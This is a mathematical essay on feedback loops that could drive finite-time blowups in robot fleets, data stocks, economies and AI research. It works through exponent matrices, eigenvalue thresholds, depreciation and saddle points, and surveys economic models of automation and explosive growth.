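| 0.6 | 0 | 1.1 | (t* − t)^−15 | 30 years | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | an exponential | none | 12 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | the 15th power of time | none | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | the cube of time | none | 6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.05 | (t* − t)^−25 | 50 years | 14 |

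With these links and m = 0, the loop would need a c above 2 to blow up. With c = 1, as here, it blows up if m is just above 0.5. The loop with m = 0.8 and v = 0 follows the same path as the basic loop with c = 3, so a strong direct contribution from the fleet can have the same effect as an implausibly strong response to capability.

Falling novelty matters much more when m is well below one. At m = 0.8, raising v from 0 to 1 delays the blowup from ten years to fifty, and any v of 1.5 or more prevents it. At m = 0.6, a v of 1 already brings the sum down to 0.85. At m = 1, no finite v can prevent the blowup, though a v of 1 delays it from six years to ten.

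If the links in the table seem reasonable, whether the fleet explodes depends mainly on m. Someone who thinks m is 0.4 and someone who thinks it is 0.8 would disagree about the fleet's whole future, and their five-year forecasts would differ by a factor of about three.

### An economy that learns from its own output

The most complete model of this loop, in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), covers a whole economy rather than a fleet. It divides all production into a continuum of tasks that either people or capital can do, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Capital includes robots, data centres and computing power. Its productivity in a task rises as D^η, where D is the data on that task and η lies between zero and one, so data has diminishing returns.

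Each unit of a task completed also produces one unit of data about that task, whether a person or a machine does the work. People therefore generate the data that later allows machines to replace them.

In the economists' model, firms automate more tasks even when the amounts of capital and labour are fixed, because capital becomes more productive as data accumulates. Whether nearly all tasks are eventually automated depends on how readily buyers switch between them when relative prices change. If switching is hard, the economy needs some of every task, which draws capital and workers into the tasks with little data. Those tasks then accumulate data and become automated too. If switching is easy and tasks differ enough, capital can crowd into a few tasks with plenty of data and leave the rest to people. The threshold is an elasticity of substitution of 1/η, or 5 when η is 0.2. This result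 assumes that data from one task is useless for others. If data can spread from every task to every other, directly or through intermediate tasks, nearly all tasks end up automated however easy it is to switch.

Even when full automation is the limit, the last tasks take a very long time. Let x be the share of tasks that people still do. The fixed workforce spreads over these tasks, so each gets output, and data, in proportion to 1/x. Firms hand a task to machines when its data makes capital cheap enough, which keeps x proportional to D^(−η). Together these relations give D' proportional to D^η. This is the single-stock equation with an exponent below one, so D grows as a power of time, and the labour share of tasks falls as

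x ∝ t^(−η/(1−η))

With η = 0.2, the share falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of time, so the elapsed time must grow sixteenfold to halve it. With η = 0.5, the elapsed time only has to double. The decline can be fast at first. In one of the paper's numerical examples, automation spreads quickly and then slows once machines do about 95% of the tasks.

### Why any positive data exponent is enough

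The result changes when households can save part of output and invest it in more capital. Proposition 7 of *Data-Driven Automation* states that there is then an optimal path on which, by some finite date, capital does every task and output and consumption become unbounded. This holds for any η above zero, even though capital wears out.

The proof compares the economy with a simpler one that must be smaller. Output never falls below what people could produce unaided, so data grows at least at a constant rate and D^η eventually exceeds any given level. If households save a share s of output and a share δ of capital wears out each year, capital keeps growing once s D^η exceeds δ.

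From that point the proof drops human labour altogether. The remaining economy has two equations:

K' = s D^η K − δK

D' = D^η K

A comparison theorem guarantees that the full economy, with its workers, stays ahead of this one. As D grows, wear becomes small beside new investment, and K' is eventually at least a fixed fraction of D'. Capital then stays above some constant multiple ω of the data stock. Putting K ≥ ωD into the data equation gives

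D' ≥ ω D^(1+η)

The exponent exceeds one whenever η is positive, so D reaches infinity in finite time and takes output with it.

In the symbols of the robot loop, this economy has m = 1 and bc = η, except that data comes from output rather than from hours of operation, so more productive machines also generate more data each. This changes the date of the blow-up but not the condition for it, because output and capital grow at the same rate at the threshold between the two kinds of growth. For η = 0.5 and capital initially growing at 50% a year, the economy in the proof (with wear now negligible) blows up after four years, compared with six years in the first row of the table.

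The result holds for any positive η, but when η is small the blowup can be far away. On the limiting path, the time until the blowup is 1/(η g), where g is the current growth rate of capital. If capital grows at 3% a year and η is 0.05, the blowup is more than 600 years away.

### The assumptions that carry the result

Data never loses its value in this model. The economists justify this assumption by treating tasks as fixed, so a machine that has learned a task can always do it. The first step of the proof depends on this assumption. If records went out of date at a steady rate, human work alone could maintain only a finite stock of data, and D^η might level off before investment overtook wear.

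The tasks in the growth model are also symmetric: all start with the same data and benefit equally from more of it. Farboodi and colleagues say this makes little difference to the claim about unbounded output, and they regard their set-up as a pessimistic case because it leaves out transfers of data between tasks. Symmetry does matter for the claim about full automation, which can fail when tasks differ and are easy to substitute for one another.

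A much stronger assumption is that capital can eventually do every task, with productivity that rises without limit. The functional form comes from machine learning, where prediction error falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data. The paper assumes that productivity is the reciprocal of this error, perhaps raised to some power, and describes this assumption as "substantial". It is harder to accept for robots than for software. The reciprocal of a robot's error can grow without limit, as can its mean time between failures, but a welding robot that makes no mistakes still needs time for each weld, which limits its productivity.

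The stock of tasks is also fixed. In their conclusion, the economists consider an economy that keeps inventing new tasks, at which people have an advantage because they learn from fewer examples. Each new task is automated once it has enough data, so the outcome depends on whether new tasks appear faster than data from similar old ones can cover them.

Finally, the explosion needs a savings rate that stays above some positive level. The paper derives this condition from household choices instead of assuming it. Near the singularity the savings rate approaches 1/((1+η)θ), where θ measures how strongly households prefer steady consumption. With η = 0.5 and θ = 2, households would save a third of output.

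### People and ideas

Growth economists studied a loop with the same structure decades earlier, with people in place of robots. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an invention costs the same no matter how many people use it. More people means more inventors, and each invention raises everyone's output.

His simplest model has output Y = A p^α T^(1−α), where A is technology, p is population and T is a fixed amount of land. He adds Thomas Malthus's assumption that population rises until income per head falls to subsistence level. Better technology therefore raises population but not income per head, and population is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology's growth rate is proportional to p, and so is the population's growth rate. This is the single-stock equation with n = 2, which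 von Foerster had fitted without an economic explanation.

Kremer also tests a weaker link from people to ideas, in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. If land accounts for a tenth of production and capital adjusts, the population's growth rate then rises as p^0.9 instead of p, so the population still reaches infinity in finite time. Land's share corresponds to the fixed share 1 − m, and the condition is the same as for robots, with abc = 1 because a 1% improvement in technology raises all output by 1%. For a robot fleet, abc need not equal 1, since a 1% larger data stock may raise production by much less than 1%.

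Kremer's data, which go back a million years, fit the prediction for most of history. Between 1800 and 1960 the population multiplied by about 3.4, from 900 million to 3.0 billion, and its growth rate rose by a similar factor, from 0.58% to 2.0% a year. But by 1980 the population had reached 4.45 billion while its growth rate had fallen to 1.8%. Kremer argues that incomes gradually rise if population takes time to respond, and that people have fewer children at high incomes. Higher output then stopped leading to more people, although invention continued.

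The modern version of the argument starts from that failure. People chose to have fewer children as they became richer, but this does not apply to machines. In the software models that *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) analyses, the research workforce under full automation is proportional to the quality of the software, so better software again means more researchers.

### Labour that investment can buy

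Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. Once AI can do the work of people, labour becomes something that investment can increase, like machinery. They write output as Y = A K^β, where K combines capital and artificial workers, and let technology improve according to

A'/A ∝ A^(−φ) I^λ

Here I is spending on research, λ is the return on that spending, and φ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Output reaches infinity in finite time if β + λ/φ > 1. Substituting m for β, abc for λ and 1 + v for φ gives the condition for the robot loop.

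Their argument differs in that it puts a number on the second term, λ/φ. A study of American productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implies a value of about 0.32, so a β above 0.68 is enough. They also have a reason to expect a β near one, which economists call the replication argument. If a company builds a second factory identical to the first, with equally good workers, its output should double. However, the 0.32 describes how national research spending turns into productivity, and robot data may not have the same returns.

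They argue that growth could be very fast even if technology stays constant. If β = 1 as well, the economy grows exponentially at a rate set by the cost of an artificial worker. They estimate that hardware matching the computation of a human brain costs about $15,000, and calculate that a savings rate of 20% would then give growth of 30% a year. This estimate leaves out the cost of a robot body. They mention spot-welding robots at around $100,000 each, and if every artificial worker also needed a machine at that price, the same formula would require a savings rate above 80% to reach that growth. Mass production could make robots far cheaper, but the example shows that an m of 1 does not by itself make growth fast.

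### Objections to an m near one

One objection is that people will have to keep doing some of the work. Robots may weld and carry long before they can repair one another or negotiate with a supplier. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much the remaining tasks would limit output if automated inputs became almost free. Total output could rise at most a hundredfold if people kept 10% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, and at most eightfold if they kept 25% and the elasticity were one-third. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the second combination could prevent explosive growth.

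They reply that partial automation would still be dramatic, and that automating the last tasks would be the most valuable because it removes the remaining bottlenecks. Output would then accelerate late in the process. They think automation is unlikely to take long enough to spread the gains thinly, although they consider the difficulty of general-purpose robotics one of the more compelling reasons why it might. This argument supports a period of rapid growth but not a blowup, which a fixed remainder of human tasks rules out if the economy needs some of every task.

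Land, energy and materials raise a similar problem. Erdil and Besiroglu note that about a thousand times more solar power reaches the Earth than people use, and that built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold before these limits bind, even with no gain in efficiency. At 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth, that would take less than eighteen years. From past experience alone, they put the chance that some bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold at around 40%, then lower it after considering the specific candidates.

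The reply is a good argument against the claim that fixed resources rule out a boom, but a weaker one for a constant m. The loop in the table with m = 0.8 grows a hundredfold in six years, with four years left before t*. So a fleet could grow as if m were 0.8 for most of a decade and still run short of land or copper before t*, as its own expansion pushes m down.

Slow investment could also hold m below its value on paper, since factories and mines take years to build. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, with peaks near 15%, so their 30% threshold is only twice the best rate on record, and AI would help with the building. That is a fair point about 30%, but hyperbolic growth soon requires much faster expansion. After nine years, the loop with m = 0.8 would need to expand at 500% a year.

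Limits on borrowing are another reason for doubt. Jafari and colleagues prove that capital can grow at most exponentially if each extra unit adds less and less profit and lenders charge a positive rate of interest and advance no more than a fixed multiple of a firm's existing capital. Under these conditions, a robot maker that depends on borrowing could not grow hyperbolically, however well its robots learned. In the model economy of Farboodi and colleagues, by contrast, growing data makes every unit of capital more productive, so firms can pay for ever faster expansion out of current output without borrowing. Which assumption fits a robot company better depends on whether its earnings per robot rise with experience or fall as competitors' robots learn the same tasks.

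## Several feedback loops at once: the matrix of exponents

A robot maker has other stocks besides its fleet and its data. Its engineers build up knowledge of robot design, its suppliers improve the chips that run the software, and its profits pay for more of both. Each stock can speed up the growth of the others, so there are soon too many overlapping loops to follow by hand. But one number, calculated from all the exponents, determines whether growth reaches infinity in finite time.

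### The general rule

Call the stocks x_1, x_2 and so on, and let each grow at a rate that is a constant times a product of powers of all the stocks:

x_i' = k_i × x_1^(E_i1) × x_2^(E_i2) × x_3^(E_i3) × …

E_ij is the returns exponent from stock j to the growth of stock i. Together these numbers make a table, the *exponent matrix* E, with one row for each flow and one column for each stock. For the robot loop with own returns and falling novelty, F' = F^m D^(bc) and D' = F^a D^(−v), the table is:

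| | Fleet F | Data stock D |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of new robots, F' | m | bc |
| Flow of useful data, D' | a | −v |

Growth reaches infinity in finite time exactly when the largest real eigenvalue of E exceeds one, provided two conditions hold. First, no stock may slow the growth of another, so every entry of E off the main diagonal must be zero or positive. (A stock may slow its own growth, as the data stock does here through −v.) Second, every stock must affect every other, directly or through a chain of links.

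The matrix converts small percentage rises in the stocks into percentage rises in the flows, and in general it changes their proportions. In the running example, with a = 1 and bc = 1.5, a 1% rise in both stocks raises robot production by 1.5% and the data flow by 1%. If instead the data stock rises by 1% and the fleet by 1.225%, production rises by 1.5% and the data flow by 1.225%, so each flow's percentage rise is about 1.225 times that of its own stock. A list of rises that keeps its proportions in this way is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the multiplier, here about 1.225, is its eigenvalue.

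Under the two conditions, the Perron–Frobenius theorem implies that the matrix's largest real eigenvalue has an eigenvector whose entries are all positive. If this eigenvalue is above one and the stocks grow at percentage rates proportional to those entries, each flow rises by a larger percentage than its stock, so the growth rates keep climbing.

### The proof

Real stocks need not grow in the right proportions, so the argument has to cover every start. Write λ for the largest real eigenvalue and y_i for the logarithm of x_i. The rate of change of y_i is the percentage growth rate of x_i:

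y_i' = k_i exp(E_i1 y_1 + E_i2 y_2 + … − y_i)

Suppose first that λ is above one. The matrix also has a *left eigenvector*, a list of positive weights w_i such that, for each stock j, the sum of w_i E_ij over all i equals λ w_j. We can scale the weights to add up to one. Let G be the weighted geometric mean of the stocks, x_1^(w_1) × x_2^(w_2) × ….

The growth rate of G is the weighted arithmetic mean of the stocks' growth rates. An arithmetic mean of positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean with the same weights. Multiplying out the geometric mean, the weights turn the whole matrix into the single number λ, and the result is K × G^(λ−1), where K is the weighted geometric mean of the constants k_i. Therefore

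G' ≥ K G^λ

This is the single-stock equation with λ in place of n, except that G may grow even faster. So G reaches infinity no later than 1/((λ − 1)g), where g is the weighted geometric mean of the stocks' present growth rates, and at least one stock must reach infinity with it. For the loop with c = 3, where the fleet is growing at 50% a year and the data at 40%, this bound is 10.06 years and the exact time is ten years.

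Now suppose that λ is one or less, and let r_i be the entries of the ordinary (right) eigenvector, so that the sum of E_ij r_j over all j equals λ r_i. Divide each logarithm y_i by r_i and call the largest of these ratios M. Take the stock i that currently has the largest ratio. Every other logarithm y_j is at most M r_j, and because the cross-effects are not negative, the sum of E_ij y_j is at most λ M r_i. The diagonal entry can be negative without spoiling this step, since for stock i itself the relation is an equality. The growth rate of stock i is therefore at most

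k_i exp((λ − 1) r_i M)

With λ no greater than one and M positive, this never exceeds k_i. M can then rise no faster than a straight line, so no stock outgrows an ordinary exponential. (If M is negative, every stock is below one unit and there is nothing to prove.)

Proofs of this kind are short but easy to get wrong. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) corrects the proof of a related finite-time blowup that Jones published with two co-authors in 2019. The economist Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a valid argument. Jones prints a more elegant proof that he obtained from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

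### The robot loop again

For the basic loop, with m and v both zero, λ² = abc, so the largest eigenvalue is √(abc), which exceeds one exactly when abc does. For c = 3 it is 1.225, between the two single-stock exponents found earlier, 1.2 for the fleet and 1.25 for the data.

With own returns and falling novelty, the eigenvalues solve

(λ − m)(λ + v) = abc

If m is below one, the larger solution exceeds one when abc is greater than (1 − m)(1 + v). Dividing by 1 + v gives the earlier condition, m + abc/(1+v) > 1. If m is one or more, any positive abc makes the larger solution exceed one, and the condition also holds.

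The matrix also gives the shape of the runaway. If every stock grows as a power of the time remaining, x_i = constant × (t* − t)^(−p_i), then matching the powers on both sides of each equation requires

p_i + 1 = E_i1 p_1 + E_i2 p_2 + …

For the loop with c = 3, these equations are p_F + 1 = 1.5 p_D and p_D + 1 = p_F. The solution is p_F = 5 for the fleet and p_D = 4 for the data, as before. With ten stocks, the same method needs ten linear equations.

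### When one stock runs away and another does not

If an eigenvalue is above one, some stock becomes infinite, but not necessarily all of them. Suppose that the fleet contributes strongly to its own growth (m = 1.5) and that robots mostly duplicate one another's data (a = 0.4), with b = 0.5, c = 1 and v = 0. The largest eigenvalue is 1.62. Solving for the powers gives 2.14 for the fleet and −0.14 for the data. Because the data's power is negative, the two cannot become infinite together.

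The fleet still becomes infinite at a finite time t*. Near t* it grows as (t* − t)^(−2), so the data flow grows as (t* − t)^(−0.8). That flow also becomes infinite at t*, but it rises so late that the total collected by then is finite. If the fleet and the data stock both start at one, in units that make the constants equal one, the data stock reaches only about 6.3 by t*.

If the powers are positive, a joint runaway exists, but not every start necessarily leads to one. In the Ishiwata–Yazaki pair, each stock grows in proportion to its own cube times the other stock. Both powers are one-third, yet the smaller stock stays finite when the two start unequal.

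A quantity can also miss the runaway growth because it lies outside the loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study AI systems that speed up AI research. They separate the "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" abilities that raise economic output, and only the narrow ones feed back into the loop. Research could then accelerate without the economy doing so, if better algorithms improved the broad abilities less and less. Similarly, a robot maker's machines might become very good at assembling other robots while its warehouse customers saw much smaller gains.

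### From a matrix to a sum of loops

The largest eigenvalue is hard to guess from a table of exponents. But in many systems the loops all pass through one shared quantity, and then a sum is enough to tell whether growth becomes infinite in finite time.

The strength of a loop is the product of the exponents along it, divided by one minus the exponent on itself of each stock along the way. The division accounts for how a stock slows or speeds its own growth. For example, the data stock's exponent on itself is −v, so the data loop has strength abc/(1+v). Adding the strengths of all the loops that pass through the fleet, including its direct loop m, gives the condition already derived.

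Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build a general theory of this type for an economy in which AI does some of the work. Suppose AI systems can do a fifth of the tasks in every sector, including research. More AI workers then raise output directly, by doing the work, and indirectly, by helping to improve software, chips and other technology. Higher output pays for more chips to run more AI workers. The economists call these the technological and economic feedback loops. Growth becomes explosive when together they overcome the rising difficulty of research.

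The technological part is clearest with only two research sectors. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and H the quality of chips. With a fixed number of chips, the supply of AI labour is proportional to SH. Let z_S and z_H be the shares of research tasks that AI does in each sector, and let φ measure, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, how quickly progress gets harder. Then

S' = S^(1−φ_S) × (SH)^(z_S)

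H' = H^(1−φ_H) × (SH)^(z_H)

The first row of the exponent matrix is (1 − φ_S + z_S, z_S), and the second is (z_H, 1 − φ_H + z_H). Its largest eigenvalue exceeds one when

z_S/φ_S + z_H/φ_H > 1

Each term is the strength of one loop. AI labour improves software and chips, and each of these supplies more AI labour. A sector contributes a lot if AI does much of its research or if its problems get harder only slowly.

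### How little automation would be enough

The values of φ come from historical records of how much research each improvement has taken. To keep a technology improving at a steady percentage rate, research effort must rise by φ% for every 1% the technology improves. Davidson and colleagues use 3.1 for research in general, about 1 for software and 0.2 for chips. The value for chips is much lower because, although chipmakers have needed many more researchers over the decades, performance has risen so much that each further percentage point has required little extra effort.

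The thresholds they report follow almost directly from these numbers.

| Where AI does the tasks | Share needed for explosive growth | How the share adds up |
|---|---|---|
| Chip research only | 20% | 0.20/0.2 = 1 |
| Software and chip research | 17% | 0.17/1 + 0.17/0.2 ≈ 1 |
| Every sector, including production | 13% | 0.78 from software and chips, the rest from other sectors |

The last column applies the two-sector inequality to their thresholds. It shows that chips supply about two-thirds of the total even when AI does the same share of tasks everywhere. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues express this differently in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, where automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in final goods production.

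Much depends on this estimate, so it deserves caution. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation that studies advanced AI, uses the inverse of φ, which it calls r. For chips, it starts with an r of about 5, or a φ of 0.2. It lowers r to about 3 because human thought makes up only some 60% of the inputs to hardware research, then doubles it because more computing power also makes AI models cleverer. It then reduces r to about 4 to allow for the easy gains engineers have already made, and suggests a further cut because some experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits.

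These corrections matter for the low thresholds. If r for chips were 3, the share needed in software and chip research together would be 25% instead of 17%. If chips were as hard to improve as software, it would be 50%. That would still be a striking result, but a modest amount of automation would no longer be enough to produce it.

The thresholds also assume, as Davidson and colleagues state, that the outputs of automated and human tasks multiply together, each raised to a fixed power. Under this assumption, a shortage of human work never stops growth, because more AI work can always make up for it. They think such shortages are important bottlenecks in reality, but they find that automating new tasks fast enough can keep growth explosive.

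Growth speeds up well before the threshold. By their calculation, automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the economy's long-run growth, and most of the remaining effect comes between 8% and 13%. In a loop of strength 0.5, an initial gain leads to a second gain half its size, then a third a quarter its size, and so on, for a total of twice the original. At strength 0.9, the total is ten times the original. So an economy could be growing several times faster than before and still be below the threshold.

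### The six-year simulation

In the paper's simple simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector.

In the inequality, full automation of software research contributes 1/1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold, so software alone would give ordinary exponential growth. The 5% in chip research adds 0.25, which raises the total above the threshold. The result therefore depends on two uncertain numbers. If φ for software were 1.5 instead of 1, software and chips together would contribute only 0.92, and the other sectors at 5% might or might not make up the difference.

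The simulation also leaves out bottlenecks, and the paper presents it as an illustrative calculation. The paper warns that, close to the threshold, output may take many decades to diverge even when growth is explosive. The robot loop is also slow near its threshold, taking a hundred years to diverge when the product of its exponents is 1.05. The six-year figure assumes that progress starts at its recent, very fast pace and that all software research is automated from the start. The more useful finding is probably that a small amount of automation in a sector where research stays easy can matter more than a large amount elsewhere.

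### Where a loop through robot data would enter

In the fullest model by Cunningham and colleagues, better AI raises output, higher output generates data, and data makes AI better. The strength of this loop is the exponent from capability to output multiplied by the exponent from data to capability. In the robot symbols this is bc, which equals abc with a = 1 because they assume that data accumulates in proportion to output. They point out that "output" can mean the revenue of a single firm, which makes the model close to one of a robot company.

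Their condition for accelerating growth adds together three groups of loops: the one in which AI improves algorithms, those in which output pays for training computers and produces data, and those in which output pays for the computing used in research. They roughly measure the first group using Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. For that loop to sustain itself, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, so the loop has roughly 0.6 of the required strength, though they think it has been getting stronger. They give no figure for the data loop because hardly any estimates exist of what AI laboratories spend on data.

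The following extension is arithmetic built on these models, not a result from either paper. In the terms of Davidson and colleagues, gathering data behaves like a research sector whose φ is 1 + v. New records become harder to find as the archive grows, just as new ideas do, and robot-hours correspond to researcher-hours. The robot-data loop therefore adds the term abc/(1+v) to their sum.

Now let the robot maker also do research. Its design knowledge, A, grows as A' = A^(1−φ) F^z, where z is the percentage by which research effort rises when the fleet grows by 1%. If production is proportional to A, the fleet follows F' = F^m D^(bc) A, and the condition becomes

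m + abc/(1+v) + z/φ > 1

Suppose m = 0.5, a = 1, b = 0.5, c = 1 and v = 1, and research effort grows in step with the fleet, so z = 1. If robot design is as hard to improve as technology in general (φ = 3.1), the three terms are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.32, which add up to 1.07. Without the research term the sum is 0.75, and without the data term it is 0.82, so the fleet needs both loops to grow to infinity in finite time. Even with both, the sum is only slightly above 1, and a fleet growing at 50% a year on its limiting path is 43 years from the blowup. If robot design improved as readily as AI software has (φ = 1), the sum would be 1.75 and the blowup would be six years away.

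Adding terms makes it easy to count one improvement twice. Suppose an analyst estimates b from several years of robot performance records, during which engineers were also rewriting the software. The estimate would include some gains that came from the engineers' work rather than from data, so adding a research term would exaggerate the total. Forethought's note simply adds its r values for software, chip technology and chip production, though it acknowledges that errors in these values are correlated. If extra intelligence helps research less than expected, all the loops are weaker.

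The chip-production loop is also the one that includes robots. Forethought applies the replication argument to robots that build robots, which makes r at least one, and any improvement in the robots raises it further. In the robot notation, this is m = 1 plus any positive data or research term. The note gives this loop a very roughly 80% chance of being able to sustain acceleration on its own, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. That estimate rests mostly on the judgement that m will be close to one once machines can do all the physical work.

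### A reproduction number for research

Epidemiologists ask whether each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same test to AI research. His reproduction number is

R_AI = (recursive gain × share transmitted) / hardening

The recursive gain is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. The share transmitted is the part of that gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system. Hardening is the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R_AI is above one, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds of development, and when it is below one, the effect dies away.

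R_AI is the same kind of quantity as a loop strength. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale. If the gain and the hardening are constant and feedback is immediate, converting back from logarithms gives the single-stock equation with n = 1 + transmitted gain − hardening. R_AI is the ratio of the transmitted gain to the hardening, so n exceeds one exactly when R_AI does. In the two-sector inequality, the transmitted gain corresponds to z and the hardening to φ.

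His interpretation is more cautious, because he treats R_AI as a local measure that changes along the way. In his main scenarios, research can approach a frontier but not pass it, and hardening rises without limit near the frontier, so R_AI must eventually fall below one, whatever happened earlier. The table shows his results for two milestones, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which he sets for illustration at 50% and 80% of the way to the frontier. The peak values follow from his formula.

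| Recursive gain | Highest R_AI | Years to the 50% mark | Years to the 80% mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The second row shows that a loop can matter without crossing the threshold: it never comes close to sustaining itself, but it still brings the later milestone forward by 22 years. The loop in the third row crosses the threshold only slightly and for a limited time, yet it saves 71 years. Burtsev chose the baseline so that the first milestone falls in 2050, in line with a survey of experts, but he had no measurements of the gain, the hardening or the share transmitted. The rows compare mechanisms and are not forecasts.

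R_AI also separates the speed of progress from its tendency to speed up. Doubling the research budget makes capability grow faster in his model but does not change R_AI, just as the constants k_i do not change the eigenvalue. Fast growth in capability is therefore weak evidence of a self-amplifying loop. In his model, an improvement takes half a year to affect research. This delay does not change the threshold, but it limits the speed of amplification. Ord likewise expects a period of accelerating progress to end when developers can no longer shorten the time between generations.

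For several competing laboratories, Burtsev replaces the single number with a matrix. Each entry is the gain that one laboratory's improvements bring to another, divided by the receiving laboratory's hardening. If the largest eigenvalue exceeds one, the group as a whole amplifies its improvements, even when no member could do so alone. In one scenario, three laboratories that are each below the threshold but share their advances freely get from the first milestone to the second in 2.8 years. Closed laboratories take 6.1 years, even though they put more effort into research and one of them starts exactly at the threshold.

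The same would be true of robot makers that pool their data. Suppose three firms each have a loop of strength 0.6, and each also gains 0.25 from the improvements of each of the other two. The largest eigenvalue is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1, so the industry would be above the threshold of 1 even though each firm's own loop is below it.

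## Wear, outdated data and the smallest fleet that can take off

Robots wear out, and old records lose their value when the machines or the work change. The economy of Farboodi and colleagues includes wear and still takes off from any start, partly because they assume that data lasts. In the basic robot loop, the two losses together change the result:

F' = D^p − d1 F

D' = F^q − d2 D

Here d1 is the share of the fleet that retires each year, and d2 is the share of the archive's value that is lost each year. If d1 is 0.2, robots last five years on average. As before, p = bc and q = a.

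### Where gains and losses balance

Both stocks hold steady when D^p = d1 F and F^q = d2 D. Apart from an empty loop, one pair of values satisfies both equations:

F* = (d1 d2^p)^(1/(pq−1))

D* = (d1^q d2)^(1/(pq−1))

To see whether the loop returns to this balance after a disturbance, let f and g be small percentage departures of the fleet and the data from F* and D*. They follow

f' = d1 (p g − f)

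g' = d2 (q f − g)

Suppose the archive is 1% too large. Production rises by p per cent, the fleet settles p per cent higher, and the data flow then supports an archive pq per cent larger than before. If pq is below one, each pass round the loop shrinks the disturbance, so the balance is stable. If pq is above one, each pass enlarges it. (Formally, the system has two rates of change near the balance. Their sum is −(d1 + d2) and their product is d1 d2 (1 − pq), so both are negative when pq is below one, and one is positive when pq is above one.)

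With losses, a weak loop therefore levels off, even if land and demand are unlimited. In the earlier loop with p = 0.5 and q = 1, yearly production starts at 50% of the fleet, and without losses the fleet grew as the cube of time. If 20% of the robots and 16% of the data disappear each year, the fleet stops growing at 26 times its starting size.

### The saddle and the dividing line

When pq exceeds one, the balance point is a *saddle*, like a mountain pass. A ball rolling exactly along the ridge comes to rest at the pass, but the slightest push to either side sends it down into a valley.

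A phase diagram, with the data stock D on the horizontal axis and the fleet F on the vertical axis, shows where the loop goes from every starting point. On the curve F = D^p/d1, production exactly replaces retired robots, and the fleet grows at any point below it. On the curve F^q = d2 D, new data exactly replaces outdated data, and the data stock grows at any point above it. The curves cross at the saddle. Both stocks grow in the widening wedge between the curves to the upper right of the saddle, and both shrink in the wedge to the lower left.

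The dividing line runs through the saddle from upper left to lower right. It slopes down because each stock helps the other grow, so a loop that starts with more data needs fewer robots to take off. A loop that starts above the line grows to infinity in finite time, because production outgrows wear as the stocks rise, while one that starts below it declines until it has no robots or data.

The product condition is therefore still necessary for a blowup but no longer sufficient. Jafari and colleagues include a similar loss in their equation for an AI firm's capital, K' = rK^ζ − δK − χ, where δ is depreciation and χ is spending on operations and compliance. If χ is zero and ζ exceeds one, capital grows only if it starts above (δ/r)^(1/(ζ−1)). They also conclude that a singularity requires ζ above one and a position beyond a critical boundary, although the boundary they define separates policies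 and technologies, not starting sizes.

### How losses delay or prevent the blowup

The dividing line can be calculated exactly if the loss rates are in the ratio p + 1 to q + 1. For the loop with p = 1.5 and q = 1, losses of 20% for the fleet and 16% for the data meet this condition. Write F = e^(−0.2t) f and D = e^(−0.16t) g, so that f and g now stand for the stocks with the losses undone. Then

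f' = e^(−0.04t) g^1.5

g' = e^(−0.04t) f

These are the equations without losses, except that both rates slow by 4% a year. The loop follows the same path as it would without losses, but ever more slowly, and never gets past the point that path would have reached in 1/0.04 = 25 years. It takes off only if the same start without losses would have grown to infinity in less than 25 years.

Without wear and outdated data, the running example blows up in ten years, which is soon enough that it still blows up with them, after 12.8 years. The fleet's initial 50% growth rate is now measured before retirements. If the example starts with an archive worth ten years of the fleet's work, blow-up takes 46 years instead of 21. A fleet a thousandth as large on the limiting path would have taken about 40 years, which is too long, so it now dies out. The smallest viable fleet on that path is about a hundredth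 the size of the present one.

This threshold exists only if robots wear out and data also goes out of date. If robots wear out but data lasts, the stock of data never shrinks and the factory in this model keeps using it to build robots, so even a tiny fleet eventually takes off when pq exceeds one. The same is true if data goes out of date but robots last forever.

### When the product is exactly one

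At pq = 1, both curves in the phase diagram are multiples of D^p, so they never cross. Whether the loop grows or decays then depends on the constants in F' = k3 D^p − d1 F and D' = k1 F^q − d2 D, and not on its starting size. The loop grows exponentially if k3 k1^p is greater than d1 d2^p, and decays exponentially if it is smaller.

For p = q = 1 and the usual 50% growth before losses, the left side is 0.25. Losses of 20% and 16% reduce the growth rate to 32% a year. If robots retired at 50% a year and the data lost value at 60% a year, the right side would be 0.3, and the fleet would shrink by about 5% a year.

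### A fleet that builds itself

The threshold is easier to picture when robots build robots. Suppose each robot builds s D^p others a year, where s is a constant, and that data lasts:

F' = F (s D^p − d)

D' = F

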